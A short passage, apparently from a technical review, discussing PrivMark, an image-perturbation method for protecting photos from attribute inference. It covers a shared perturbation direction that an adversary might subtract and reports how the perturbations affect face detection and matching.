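PrivMark may also leave a recognisable pattern. For each image, a small network first produces a rough perturbation, and 93.6% of the energy in these perturbations lies along a single shared direction. Later steps adapt the perturbation to each photograph, but an adversary with many protected images might still estimate the common part and subtract it.

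The easiest adaptation is to replace the vision-language model with a face classifier such as DeepFace. Xing and colleagues didn't test this, but they ran a face detector and a face matcher. The detector missed about a third of the faces, and the average similarity between the original and altered templates was 0.50, compared with 0.75 for random noise. PrivMark therefore disrupts face software, although this experiment measured identity, not gender. The disruption would also be a drawback for anyone who wants the altered selfie to match their other photographs.
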